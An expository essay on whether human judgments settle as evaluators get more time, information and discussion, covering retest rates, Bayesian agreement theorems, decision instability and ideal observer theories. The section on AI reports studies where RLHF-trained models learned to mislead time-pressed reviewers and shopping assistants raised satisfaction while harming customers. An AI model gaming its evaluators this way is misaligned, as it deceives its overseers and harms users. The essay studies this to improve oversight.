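# Whether human evaluation converges as care, time and deliberation increase

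## What it means for evaluation to converge

Human evaluation is the practice of asking people to judge how good, true or acceptable something is. Teachers grade essays, referees assess papers, juries decide cases, and paid raters score the answers of AI systems. People make most of these judgments once and quickly. Many institutions nonetheless rest on the belief that a judge with more time, better information or a few colleagues to argue with would move towards a stable verdict, which the quick judgment approximates. Appeals courts and second medical opinions would be hard to justify without some belief of this kind. Whether it is true is partly a theoretical question and partly an experimental one.

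Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may withhold rent until her landlord repairs the boiler, and an evaluator must rate the answer good or bad. After thirty seconds, the evaluator rates it good because it is clear and cites a statute. After half an hour with a copy of the statute, the evaluator changes the rating to bad because the answer omits a duty to give the landlord written notice. Two colleagues then join, and one points out that the tenant had mentioned sending a letter, so the rating returns to good. These three ratings don't determine what a fourth would be. The rating may stay good, another look may reveal another flaw, or the third rating may have depended on which colleague spoke first.

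Let x be the item and V0(x), V1(x), V2(x) and so on be successive verdicts on it, where each step adds care. A verdict can be a choice, a score or a probability. Care can grow through more time, more information, more argument, more people or more reviews of the same item, and these do not lie on one scale. A panel of twelve with five minutes has more people but less time than a single reader with a free afternoon. In the boiler case, V1 added both time and information, and V2 added both people and argument, so nobody could tell from the three ratings what effect each addition had.

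### Four patterns in a run of verdicts

**Convergence** means that verdicts settle as care increases. Good-or-bad ratings converge if every verdict after some step is the same, as in bad, good, good, good, good. Scores converge if the differences between later verdicts shrink towards zero, as in 4, 7, 6, 6.4, 6.3. No finite run can prove convergence, since the next verdict could always break the pattern. In practice, the evidence for convergence is that reversals become rarer at each step, where a reversal is a change to the opposite verdict when the same item is evaluated again.

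**Oscillation** means that verdicts keep switching between good and bad no matter how much care increases. This could happen if every new argument exposed a flaw in the one before and the supply of arguments never ran out. A short alternating run could also be chance. An evaluator who decided each verdict by tossing a fair coin would alternate perfectly over five verdicts about one time in sixteen, so one such run is weak evidence of oscillation.

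**Path dependence** means that the final verdict depends on the starting point or on the order in which information and arguments arrive. A single run cannot reveal it. Suppose two panels score the same grant application out of ten. The panel that hears the enthusiastic referee first gives successive scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7, and the panel that hears the critic first gives 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Both panels have the same material by the end and both converge, but their final scores differ by three points.

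**Process drift** means that the procedure pushes verdicts in one direction regardless of the item's quality. Suppose a fresh reviewer looks for faults in each round and can deduct points but never restore them. A strong application might score 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 over five rounds, while a weak one scores 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and looks settled only because the scale ends at 1. Evaluators can detect drift by putting items of known quality through the procedure and checking whether the good ones' scores fall along with the bad ones'.

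### Settling, agreeing and being right

All four definitions concern sequences of verdicts. They do not cover whether different people or procedures reach the same verdict, or whether that verdict is correct. Research on labelling data has long separated these questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (one annotator's consistency over time), reproducibility (agreement between annotators) and accuracy (closeness to a given standard). Poor stability reduces the other two, because an annotator who contradicts herself cannot consistently match a colleague or a standard, but a stable annotator may still disagree with both.

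People can be fairly consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They repeated six pairs in every session, over ten sessions in two weeks. On one contested pair, 52.9% of all responses favoured the first patient and 47.1% the second, yet individual participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time.

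The same gap appears in ratings of language models. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two model responses were in meaning. They agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But when they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, they were highly consistent with their earlier ratings.

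Part of a judgment can also settle while the rest does not. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story, then repeat the task months later. In all three myths, the expert divided the text in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The study covers only one reader and three texts, but it is a reason not to treat the verdict as a single thing when a task has several parts.

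Even a settled verdict that everyone agrees on can be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, an essay on handing AI safety research over to AI systems, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to drop it. An experimenter can measure correctness directly only for checkable questions, whose answers someone can establish independently of the evaluators' opinions. For the kidney cases, people dispute whether there is a correct verdict apart from the one careful evaluators reach.

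### The retest rate

People contradict themselves even when nothing relevant has changed. The retest rate is how often their verdicts change when they are asked the same question again with no added care. It is the baseline for any claim about reversals.

Suppose an evaluator calls the boiler answer good with probability 0.7 each time, independently of earlier verdicts. Two verdicts from this evaluator will differ with probability 0.42, because good followed by bad and bad followed by good each have probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If an experimenter collects one quick and one careful verdict from many such evaluators, about 42% of the pairs will differ, the same proportion as if both verdicts had been quick. That 42% is therefore not evidence that care changes evaluators' minds.

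Care can also have an effect when quick and careful verdicts disagree less often than two quick verdicts do. Suppose care raises the probability of "good" from 0.7 to 0.9. Quick and careful verdicts then differ in 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of pairs, compared with 42% for two quick verdicts, so an experimenter who looked only for an excess over that baseline would miss the effect. They would see it by comparing careful verdicts with each other, since these differ only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A sound design therefore needs three rates of disagreement, for quick against quick, quick against careful, and careful against careful.

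Strictly speaking, the evaluator with a fixed probability of 0.7 never converges. The probability is stable, but successive verdicts will always differ 42% of the time. Irving (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, models human judges in this way in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, where a judge takes in a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. Repetition reduces random error without any further deliberation. The majority of five independent verdicts from the same evaluator is "good" 84% of the time, and two such majorities disagree only 27% of the time. Repetition makes systematic error worse, because if people reliably get a question wrong, a majority of their verdicts is even more likely to be wrong. On Irving's account, a procedure has to avoid such an error by asking different questions.

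The kidney study reports stability, meaning the share of a person's more frequent answer, which has to be converted to a retest rate. Someone who picks the same patient eight times in ten is 80% stable, but their retest rate is 36% rather than 20%, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers disagree. In the larger of the two studies, average stability on the three contested pairs of patients was 86% to 88%, which comes to a retest rate of very roughly 20% after allowing for the spread between participants. On the three pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient, stability was 99% or higher. The sample was small (52 people in the analysis, concentrated in the United States), so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between easy and hard items. Retest rates vary so much with the item that a baseline from easy items can't be used for hard ones.

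Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that inattention explained the wavering. On the contested pairs, answers that broke with a participant's usual choice took longer on average, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. Participants set their own pace, so close calls most likely caused both the slowness and the wavering. These timings don't show whether requiring people to take more time would help.

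A person who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the measured rate of changed answers too low. These studies therefore use long delays and reversed orders. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients left to right and shuffled the order of their features to make repeated cases harder to notice.

### Why the question matters for AI

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model so that its outputs score highly. The judgments are a proxy for qualities such as whether an answer is true or a program works. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

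In the simplest case, a high score overstates an output's worth even though nobody is gaming the evaluation. Suppose the proxy score is the output's true worth plus random error, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. An output chosen because it scored 4 then has an expected worth of 2, since on average half of its score is error. The shortfall grows as selection becomes stricter. Expected worth still rises with the score, so optimisation here achieves less than the scores suggest but does no harm. In other settings it does harm. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective. The outcome depends partly on how common extreme values and extreme errors are. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation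 stays useful when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, which researchers call benign Goodhart.

Sometimes the proxy is a quick verdict and the target is a slow, careful one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They take the true target to be correctness, which in practice usually comes from experts working without time limits. Their proxy is the approval of people who had three minutes for a question about a long text or ten minutes for a program. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task, but correctness barely changed. Reviewers also became less accurate. In one version of the reading task, which asked them to choose between two answers, their error rate rose from 43% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

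These were small models, and the people who gave untimed verdicts had never seen the model's arguments. The study therefore shows that such arguments can persuade hurried readers to abandon the right answer, but not whether readers with unlimited time would resist them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar split between earlier and later verdicts. When they trained shopping assistants on customers' satisfaction at the end of a conversation, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. They scored true utility by whether the purchase met the customer's requirement and at what price. Training on feedback given after a simulated outcome of the purchase raised both satisfaction and true utility. Language models played the customers during training, but the later feedback also did better in a study with human participants.

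Both experiments could measure the damage because the target was checkable. Many of the judgments that people would like AI systems to get right can't be checked this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls these fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree, in contrast to crisp tasks such as proving a theorem. A natural approach is to define the target as whatever a more careful evaluator would say, but this works only if verdicts settle as care increases. If they converge, the target is the limit of V0(x), V1(x), V2(x) and so on, and the error of a quick verdict is its distance from that limit. If they oscillate, there is no limit, and whether the first rating of the boiler answer was a mistake depends on whether one stops at the second verdict or the third. Under path dependence there are several limits, and whoever sets the order of the evidence determines which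 one the evaluator reaches. Under process drift the limit may exist, but it reflects the procedure's bias, which a system trained against it will learn.

Some purposes require less than convergence. To show that quick ratings mislead, we only need the next verdict to be reliably better than the first, and we don't need to know where the sequence ends. But any fixed level of care becomes a proxy once a system optimises against it, so stronger optimisation calls for verdicts made with more care. Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could measure human judges' error rate on questions that have no ground truth. Irving replied that in some cases teams with more expertise and more time would give more accurate answers. That may well be right, but it leaves uncertain which cases those are.

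Some writers doubt that evaluation has a fixed target to converge on. The essay *Goodhart* argues that even exact knowledge of a person's brain would allow different conclusions about what that person wants. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that AI systems may change the preferences by which people evaluate them, in which case the sequence of verdicts depends on the system being evaluated. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) assesses an outcome by the person's preferences at a chosen time instead of by a limit, which is workable but requires someone to choose the time.

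Other proposals depend more heavily on convergence. *Position* (2026) describes Coherent Extrapolated Volition as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. This proposal needs idealised reflection to lead to a definite result. One possible standard that Anthropic names for the ethics of its AI model Claude is a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they grew, though Anthropic does not assume that one exists. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* acknowledges that this method also depends on "good human input".

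No one body of evidence covers the whole question. Formal models identify assumptions under which repeated judgment must settle, but only experiments can show whether people satisfy them. Philosophers ask whether ideal reflection would lead a person to one endpoint or any of several, but nobody can run that experiment to its end. Giving one person more time or a second look can isolate a single kind of care, provided that the experimenter measures the retest rate. Studies of juries, panels and citizen groups show whether discussion brings people together and in which direction it moves them, but on questions whose answers can't be checked, they cannot show whether the group moved towards the truth. AI debate experiments that use checkable questions can measure correctness directly. Researchers who recheck the labels in a dataset can measure how often ordinary working judgments are reversed.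 Panels that follow experts for months or years come closest to a long run of verdicts on one item, but the world changes between verdicts.

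## Formal results on when repeated judgment settles

Most formal work on repeated judgment treats a verdict as a probability and assumes that evaluators revise it by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to state in odds. If an evaluator gives a probability of 0.9 that the boiler answer is good, her odds are 9 to 1 in favour. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the answer were good than if it were bad. Few people reason this exactly, but the model lets theorists prove what would follow if people did, and then ask which assumption has failed when verdicts don't settle.

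A lone evaluator who follows the rule should expect to settle. Her present probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls this principle Belief Reflection and credits it to Bas van Fraassen. If she can foresee that another hour with the statute will lower her estimate, she has reason to lower it now. Process drift that she can predict is therefore a sign that she isn't following the rule.

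The principle also limits oscillation. Because her changes have no predictable direction, their squares add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is her starting probability. If she starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.25, and a single jump from 0.25 to 0.75 is enough to reach it. Her total may exceed the limit on one question, but evaluators whose totals exceed it on most questions are overreacting to the evidence or misjudging how reliable it is.

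### Different starting points, shared evidence

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the boiler answer is good. They then hear from independent housing lawyers, each of whom is twice as likely to endorse a good answer as a bad one, so every endorsement doubles the odds. Ana's odds start at 9 and Ben's at 1/9. After five endorsements, Ana's odds are 288, a probability of about 0.997, and Ben's are about 3.6, a probability of 0.78. After ten, their probabilities are about 0.9999 and 0.99.

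If Ben has to say "good" or "bad", his verdict changes from "bad" to "good" at the fourth endorsement, when his probability that the answer is good rises from 0.47 to 0.64. With mixed evidence he needs more reports. If lawyers endorse a good answer two times in three, he will need about fifteen, ten for and five against, to become as confident as five straight endorsements would make him.

Ana's odds stay 81 times Ben's whatever evidence they share. Their probabilities converge only because both approach 1. For most purposes 0.9999 and 0.99 amount to the same verdict, but Ana sees about one chance in 9,000 that the answer is bad, while Ben sees one in 115. That difference might matter to someone deciding whether to send the answer to a million tenants.

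In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result for two people who start with different probabilities for an endless stream of observations and then see the same stream. Under a condition called absolute continuity, their forecasts of everything still to come merge, meaning that the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains the condition. If Ben gives some probability to everything that Ana considers possible, Ana can be certain that their forecasts will merge. For Ben to be certain too, Ana must also give some probability to everything that he considers possible. The theorem does not limit how long merging can take.

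The simplest way to break the condition is for someone to start with odds of zero. If Ben is certain that the answer is bad, his odds stay at 0 however many times they are doubled. The condition can also fail in a less obvious way, because it covers infinite streams of reports as well as finite ones. Suppose Ana is certain that exactly 60% of lawyers will endorse the answer in the long run, and Ben is certain that 70% will. Neither rules out any particular run of a hundred reports, but each gives probability zero to the long-run share that the other expects. They will always forecast the next report differently, because no evidence can change what either believes about the long-run share. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on people's initial beliefs, which theorists should draw from evidence about human behaviour.

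### The same evidence read in opposite directions

Now suppose Ben thinks these lawyers endorse bad answers twice as often as good ones, because they earn their fees from disputes that bad advice causes. Each endorsement then halves his odds that the answer is good and doubles Ana's.

| Endorsements | Ana | Ben, if he trusts the lawyers | Ben, if he suspects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
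| 5 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The gap between Ana and a suspicious Ben grows from 0.8 to almost 1. Even if both had started at 0.5, five endorsements would have taken Ana to 0.97 and Ben to 0.03.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds here. Before any lawyer speaks, Ana and Ben both put the chance of an endorsement at 63%, Ana because she thinks the answer is probably good and lawyers usually endorse good answers, and Ben because he thinks the answer is probably bad and lawyers usually endorse bad ones. Their forecasts also match for every later report, so no report can show either of them to be wrong. The theorem guarantees agreement about future evidence, which Ana and Ben have in full, but they still disagree about whether the answer is good.

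Few evaluators disagree this much about what the evidence means. But *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a tiny amount of doubt about the meaning of evidence can prevent lasting agreement.

In the standard model, everyone knows exactly how often each kind of evidence appears. Suppose Ana and Ben are both certain that a lawyer judges an answer correctly 70% of the time, and 600 of 1,000 lawyers endorse a particular answer. Ana and Ben would expect about 700 endorsements if the answer were good and about 300 if it were bad, and 600 is almost seven standard deviations from 700. Both still become practically certain that the answer is good, since 600 endorsements would be far less likely for a bad answer. Because they are certain of the 70% figure, they attribute the mismatch to chance, however many reports arrive.

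Acemoglu and colleagues object that people would start to question the 70%. They imagine a university president who must decide whether to promote a candidate and hears from the head of department that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would impress her and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal.

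Suppose Ana thinks an answer has a 1/3 chance of being good and Ben thinks it has a 2/3 chance. Ana is almost sure that lawyers are right 70% of the time, and Ben is almost sure that the figure is 71%. Each allows for only a tiny error in that figure and a very small chance that lawyers' reports carry no information. If 70% of lawyers endorse the answer in the long run, Ana concludes that it is good. Ben finds the share outside the narrow range he expected, decides that the reports carry no information, and goes back to 2/3. Whatever the long-run share is, at least one of them learns nothing, and their final probabilities are at least 1/3 apart. Yet in advance, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and the other will not.

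Some kinds of small doubt do not prevent agreement. In one standard family of examples, agreement fails when the probability people give to surprising long-run shares falls slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and survives when it falls quickly, as in a normal distribution. The shape of such doubts would be very hard to measure in human evaluators, so this result explains how agreement can fail but doesn't help much in predicting when it will.

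Acemoglu and colleagues also show that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. A few reports give only coarse information, which both people read in nearly the same way. Their small disagreement about the lawyers' reliability starts to matter only after many reports, when the exact share of endorsements becomes clear enough. A panel whose scores get closer over ten rounds may therefore still diverge later. Ana and Ben each converge in the end, but on different verdicts.

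### Exchanging estimates

So far Ana and Ben have seen the same evidence, and they disagreed because they started from different probabilities or read the evidence differently. If they instead share a starting point and a reading of the evidence but have seen different parts of it, each can learn from a disagreement by asking what the other must have seen. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such people cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if the two take turns stating their estimates, each revising after hearing the other's, the exchange always ends in agreement.

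A card game shows the mechanism. Someone draws one card from nine numbered 1 to 9, and Ana and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Ana learns only whether the card is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is the 9. Each knows how the other's groups are defined. The card is a 1.

Ana knows the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she says one third. Ben knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says one half. Ana says one third again. Ben can now rule out the 4, because if Ana's group had been 4–6, his answer of one half would have shown her that the card was the 4, and she would have said she was certain. That leaves 1, 2 or 3, so he changes his estimate to one third.

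Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that, for any number of rounds n, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 rounds and then agree. Someone who watched only the early rounds could mistake this for a lasting disagreement. Forecasters who argue for months without agreeing could in principle be in such a case, but only if each worked out exactly what the other's repeated estimates implied.

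The agreed estimate can also be worse than the one their combined evidence supports. Suppose the law requires one of two forms of notice, and the boiler answer is right if the tenant sent the required form and wrong otherwise. Ana knows which form the law requires, and Ben knows which form the tenant sent. If all combinations are equally likely at the start, Ana and Ben both say 0.5. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, since each would have said 0.5 whatever they had seen. If they had told each other what they knew, they would have been certain whether the answer was right.

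According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare, and the example depends on a perfect tie. If tenants send form 1 in 60% of cases, Ana will say 0.6 when the law requires form 1 and 0.4 when it requires form 2. Ben can infer from her number which form the law requires, and so whether the forms match. But this depends on people stating exact numbers. If tenants send form 1 in 51% of cases, Ana's estimate is 0.51 or 0.49, and if she rounds it to 0.5, they are stuck again. People who exchange only "good" or "bad" round far more, so failures that are rare in the theorem may be common among real evaluators. Exchanging reasons avoids the problem, at least when people can state their reasons.

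Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, call such an exchange the prototype of a rational dialogue. The participants need the same starting probabilities, and each has to know what kinds of evidence the other might have seen and trust the other to reason correctly and report honestly. A colleague who repeats an estimate out of stubbornness would mislead anyone who reasoned as Ben does about the cards.

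### Verdicts that change finitely often

The results so far concern probabilities, which can keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts. A yes-or-no verdict either changes or stays the same, and in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, the philosopher Putnam (1965) gave an exact account of settling for such verdicts. He asked which questions a machine can answer if it may change its answer any finite number of times and does not have to signal when it has finished, as long as its last answer is correct. E. Mark Gold's "Limiting Recursion", in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, covers the same idea.

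The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. No single procedure can decide this for every program, but a trial-and-error procedure in Putnam's sense can eventually settle on the right answer. It answers "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The answer changes at most once, and the last one is always correct. But while the program is still running, the procedure gives no way to tell whether "no" is final. As Putnam puts it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

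He considered a fixed limit on the number of changes better still, and he showed which questions allow one. Some questions that trial and error can answer have no such limit. Where a limit exists, it shows that a verdict is final only after the verdict has changed the maximum number of times. If a review process guaranteed at most two reversals per item, a verdict that had been reversed twice would be final, but one that had never been reversed could still change.

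Without a limit on changes, no finite record can prove that a verdict has changed for the last time. Suppose an organisation treats a verdict as final once it has survived five further reviews. An item might stay good through those five reviews, then turn bad at the sixth and stay bad. Its verdict converges, since it changes only once, but the organisation has recorded the wrong verdict as final. Requiring fifty reviews has the same problem, because an item could turn bad at the fifty-first.

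A researcher can still bound the reversal rate statistically. If 100 items go through a round of review without a reversal, the true rate for that round is probably below 3%. Extending that bound to later rounds requires an assumption about the trend. For example, if 8% of verdicts reversed in the latest round and each later round reverses half as many as the one before, at most another 8% will reverse (4% + 2% + 1% and so on). Such a trend may not hold. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, evaluators move toward agreement for a long time and then diverge.

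### Death in Damascus

In all the cases so far, the evidence came from outside the evaluator. Deliberation works differently when the evaluator's own leaning is evidence about the question. The best-known example is in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he already knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

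Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death follows an appointment book, which names a city on the basis of highly reliable predictions made weeks before. The man will die only if he is in the city the book names. This is a problem for causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about and treats the entry in the book as already fixed. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the reasoning. If the man thinks the book probably names Damascus, he should go to Aleppo. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book names Aleppo, which makes Damascus the better choice. If he then expects to stay in Damascus, he has evidence that the book names Damascus, which makes Aleppo the better choice again.

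The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a way out in a book on the dynamics of rational deliberation (Skyrms 1990). Each time one city looks better, the man becomes a little more inclined to go there, rather than certain that he will. He then revises his beliefs about the book accordingly and compares the cities again. The online calculator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses one such rule. It measures how much better an option looks than the man's current mixture of inclinations, adds that amount to k times the option's probability, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. A larger k makes each step smaller.

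Suppose death counts as −10 and survival as 0, the predictions are perfect, and the man starts 80% inclined to go to Aleppo. That inclination then changes as follows.

| Step | Small steps (k = 10) | Large steps (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

With small steps he comes to rest at one half. With large steps he swings between about 0.11 and 0.89 forever, even with the same values, beliefs and starting point. Armendt reports more generally that, in this problem, deliberation that moves continuously towards whatever looks better is sure to reach a resting point, while deliberation in separate steps may oscillate unless the steps shrink over time. So whether the reply works depends on how strongly the deliberator reacts to each new thought.

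At the resting point, the two cities look equally good, so the man has no reason to change his mind and no reason to choose one city over the other. The essay *Dicing with death* points out that something other than deliberation must break the tie. His probability of choosing each city has settled, but if he faced the same problem repeatedly, his choices would keep varying, like the verdicts of an evaluator who always has a 70% chance of saying "good".

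Arntzenius adopts Skyrms's approach and shows when a resting point must exist. If there are finitely many acts and circumstances, and a small change in the traveller's beliefs always produces a small change in the revised beliefs, then at least one set of beliefs is stable under revision, and there may be several. Suppose that, in place of Death, a benefactor has left money in whichever city she predicted the traveller would visit. A traveller who leans slightly towards Aleppo then has reason to lean further that way and ends up certain to go there, while one who leans slightly towards Damascus ends up certain to stay. This is path dependence, and Arntzenius admits that a deliberator could come to rest at the worse of two points. He therefore requires an ideally rational person to be at the best resting point from the start. That removes the path dependence by definition and doesn't help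 someone who has to deliberate to get there. A similar question about multiple endpoints arises for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together.

Skyrms's model assumes the man has an even chance of survival at his resting point. Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher, objects that Death might be able to predict how the man's indecision will end, in which case indecision is arguably no safer than a firm plan. Armendt mentions a variant in which Death punishes anyone who leaves the choice to chance. These versions may still have a resting point, but reaching it doesn't help the man.

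Most evaluation lacks this structure. The boiler answer, for example, is good or bad whichever way the evaluator leans. The structure appears when someone predicts the evaluator and acts on the prediction. Suppose an auditor has time to inspect only one of two ledgers, and an accountant who knows her habits has put the false entries in the one he expects her to skip. As soon as she leans towards the first ledger, she has reason to open the second, and further thought only reverses her choice again. Her best course is to choose at random, in a way the accountant can't predict.

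## Philosophical arguments about ideal reflection

The formal results assume that some evidence bears on the question and that evaluators can say how strongly. Moral questions often don't meet these assumptions. For example, nobody could decide which patient ought to get a kidney by polling independent experts and doubling the odds that a patient is the right choice with each endorsement, because people disagree about who the experts would be and what an endorsement would show. Many philosophers have responded by defining the right verdict as the one a judge would reach in ideal conditions. Real verdicts could then approach that verdict as care increased, even if they never reached it. This requires ideal judgment to lead to a single verdict, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it does.

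### The ideal observer and the informed adviser

The best-known modern version of ideal observer theory comes from Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. It holds that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to EPFL's online summary of the theory, the observer knows every non-moral fact, can take all of them in vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no passions about it, is consistent, and is normal in every other way. The observer's knowledge is limited to non-moral facts because a definition that relied on knowledge of right and wrong would be circular. The philosopher Kawall stresses that the observer's approval makes an act right, rather than just indicating that it is.

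Observers who are all "normal" may still react differently. Suppose two observers who fit the description are deciding which patient should get a kidney. One responds more strongly to the years of life that a young patient stands to lose, and the other to the years that an older patient has already spent waiting. Neither has missed a fact or contradicted herself. If they would choose different patients, the theory implies either that both verdicts are right or that neither is. A defender of the theory has to show that everyone who fits the description would react alike, or else add traits to the description until they would and justify each addition.

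Peter Railton's theory is about what is good for a particular person, and people's actual desires are a poor guide to that. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Railton would imagine a version of her with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning, and ask what this adviser would want the actual woman to want, rather than what the adviser would want for herself. For example, an adviser who knew everything would have no use for a dictionary, but she would want her less informed self to own one.

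In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) explains the appeal of tying a person's good to her own motivations. If her good had nothing to do with them, it would be hard to see why she should care about it.

Railton gives each person her own adviser, and his theory could still be true if the advisers of different people disagreed. Michael Smith's 1994 account depends on agreement. He claims that fully rational people who knew the relevant facts would converge in what they want, and therefore in their moral judgments.

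### The argument from moral history

Smith argues from the history of moral debate. As Hassan sets out the argument in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, people once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other moral questions, and moral argument helped to resolve those disagreements. We can therefore expect that fully rational people would also agree about what still divides us. Smith then says that the best explanation of this tendency is that people have been converging on moral truths that reason can find, though they are far from obvious. Similarly, physicists often start by disagreeing about a hypothesis and end by agreeing, and the usual explanation is that there was a fact to discover.

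In 1985, Bernard Williams rejected the parallel between ethical and scientific convergence. He allowed that people might come to share an ethical outlook, but argued that the facts would not explain their agreement, whereas they could explain agreement in science.

Hassan suggests other possible explanations. Some speakers persuade by skill or looks. He cites an experiment in which young Chinese men were more willing to accept an unfair offer when an attractive woman made it. People also conform. In a 1936 study by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move, and their differing reports of its movement became more alike once they had to describe it to the group. Many past moral arguments also took place between groups of very unequal power, where the weaker side had little chance to object or pass on its views.

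Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how good the long-term future might be, describes a moral view that changed mainly for reasons other than argument. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it, presumably sincerely. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, or because trading partners have reason to conform. Neither cause would keep operating if the economy changed enough.

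We also judge past change by the values it left us with, so it tends to look like progress. The record is mixed by other standards. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being, could count smaller families and the growth of factory farming as serious steps backwards.

Hassan concludes that convergence alone does not support Smith, who would need a detailed history showing that people changed their minds for good reasons. That seems right, but a history of agreement produced by pressure wouldn't refute Smith either. His claim is about rational and informed people, and agreement that came from pressure is little evidence of what free argument would have produced.

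### Whether one adviser could know every life

The ideal adviser faces a problem even when she advises only one person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as that between a religious life and a secular one. Each life would change what the person loves and hates, so they would have to compare the desires of the different people they would become. Full-information theorists answer by letting an adviser know both lives completely and then choose. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable.

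A fully informed adviser's preferences could depend on the order in which she had her experiences. Suppose she is comparing life in a convent with a career in finance. Reading about a life of prayer does not tell her what it is like, so she has to live it, or imagine it just as fully. But part of what a nun's life is like may be that the nun has known no other, and an adviser who has already spent thirty years in finance cannot have that experience. If she enters the convent first, she will later bring a nun's habits to finance, which will make that life different too. The two orders could leave her with opposite preferences, and "full information" does not specify which order is correct. More information cannot remove this path dependence, because she already has every fact. Order also affects the judgments of ordinary evaluators, including professional philosophers, though experimenters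 can test this only with short cases, not whole lives.

A defender could have the adviser forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would still compare the lives after the memories came back, when she would remember the convent as someone who had also been a banker. It's also hard to say how she would react to recovering the memories of a thousand lives at once, or why anyone should trust her preferences afterwards.

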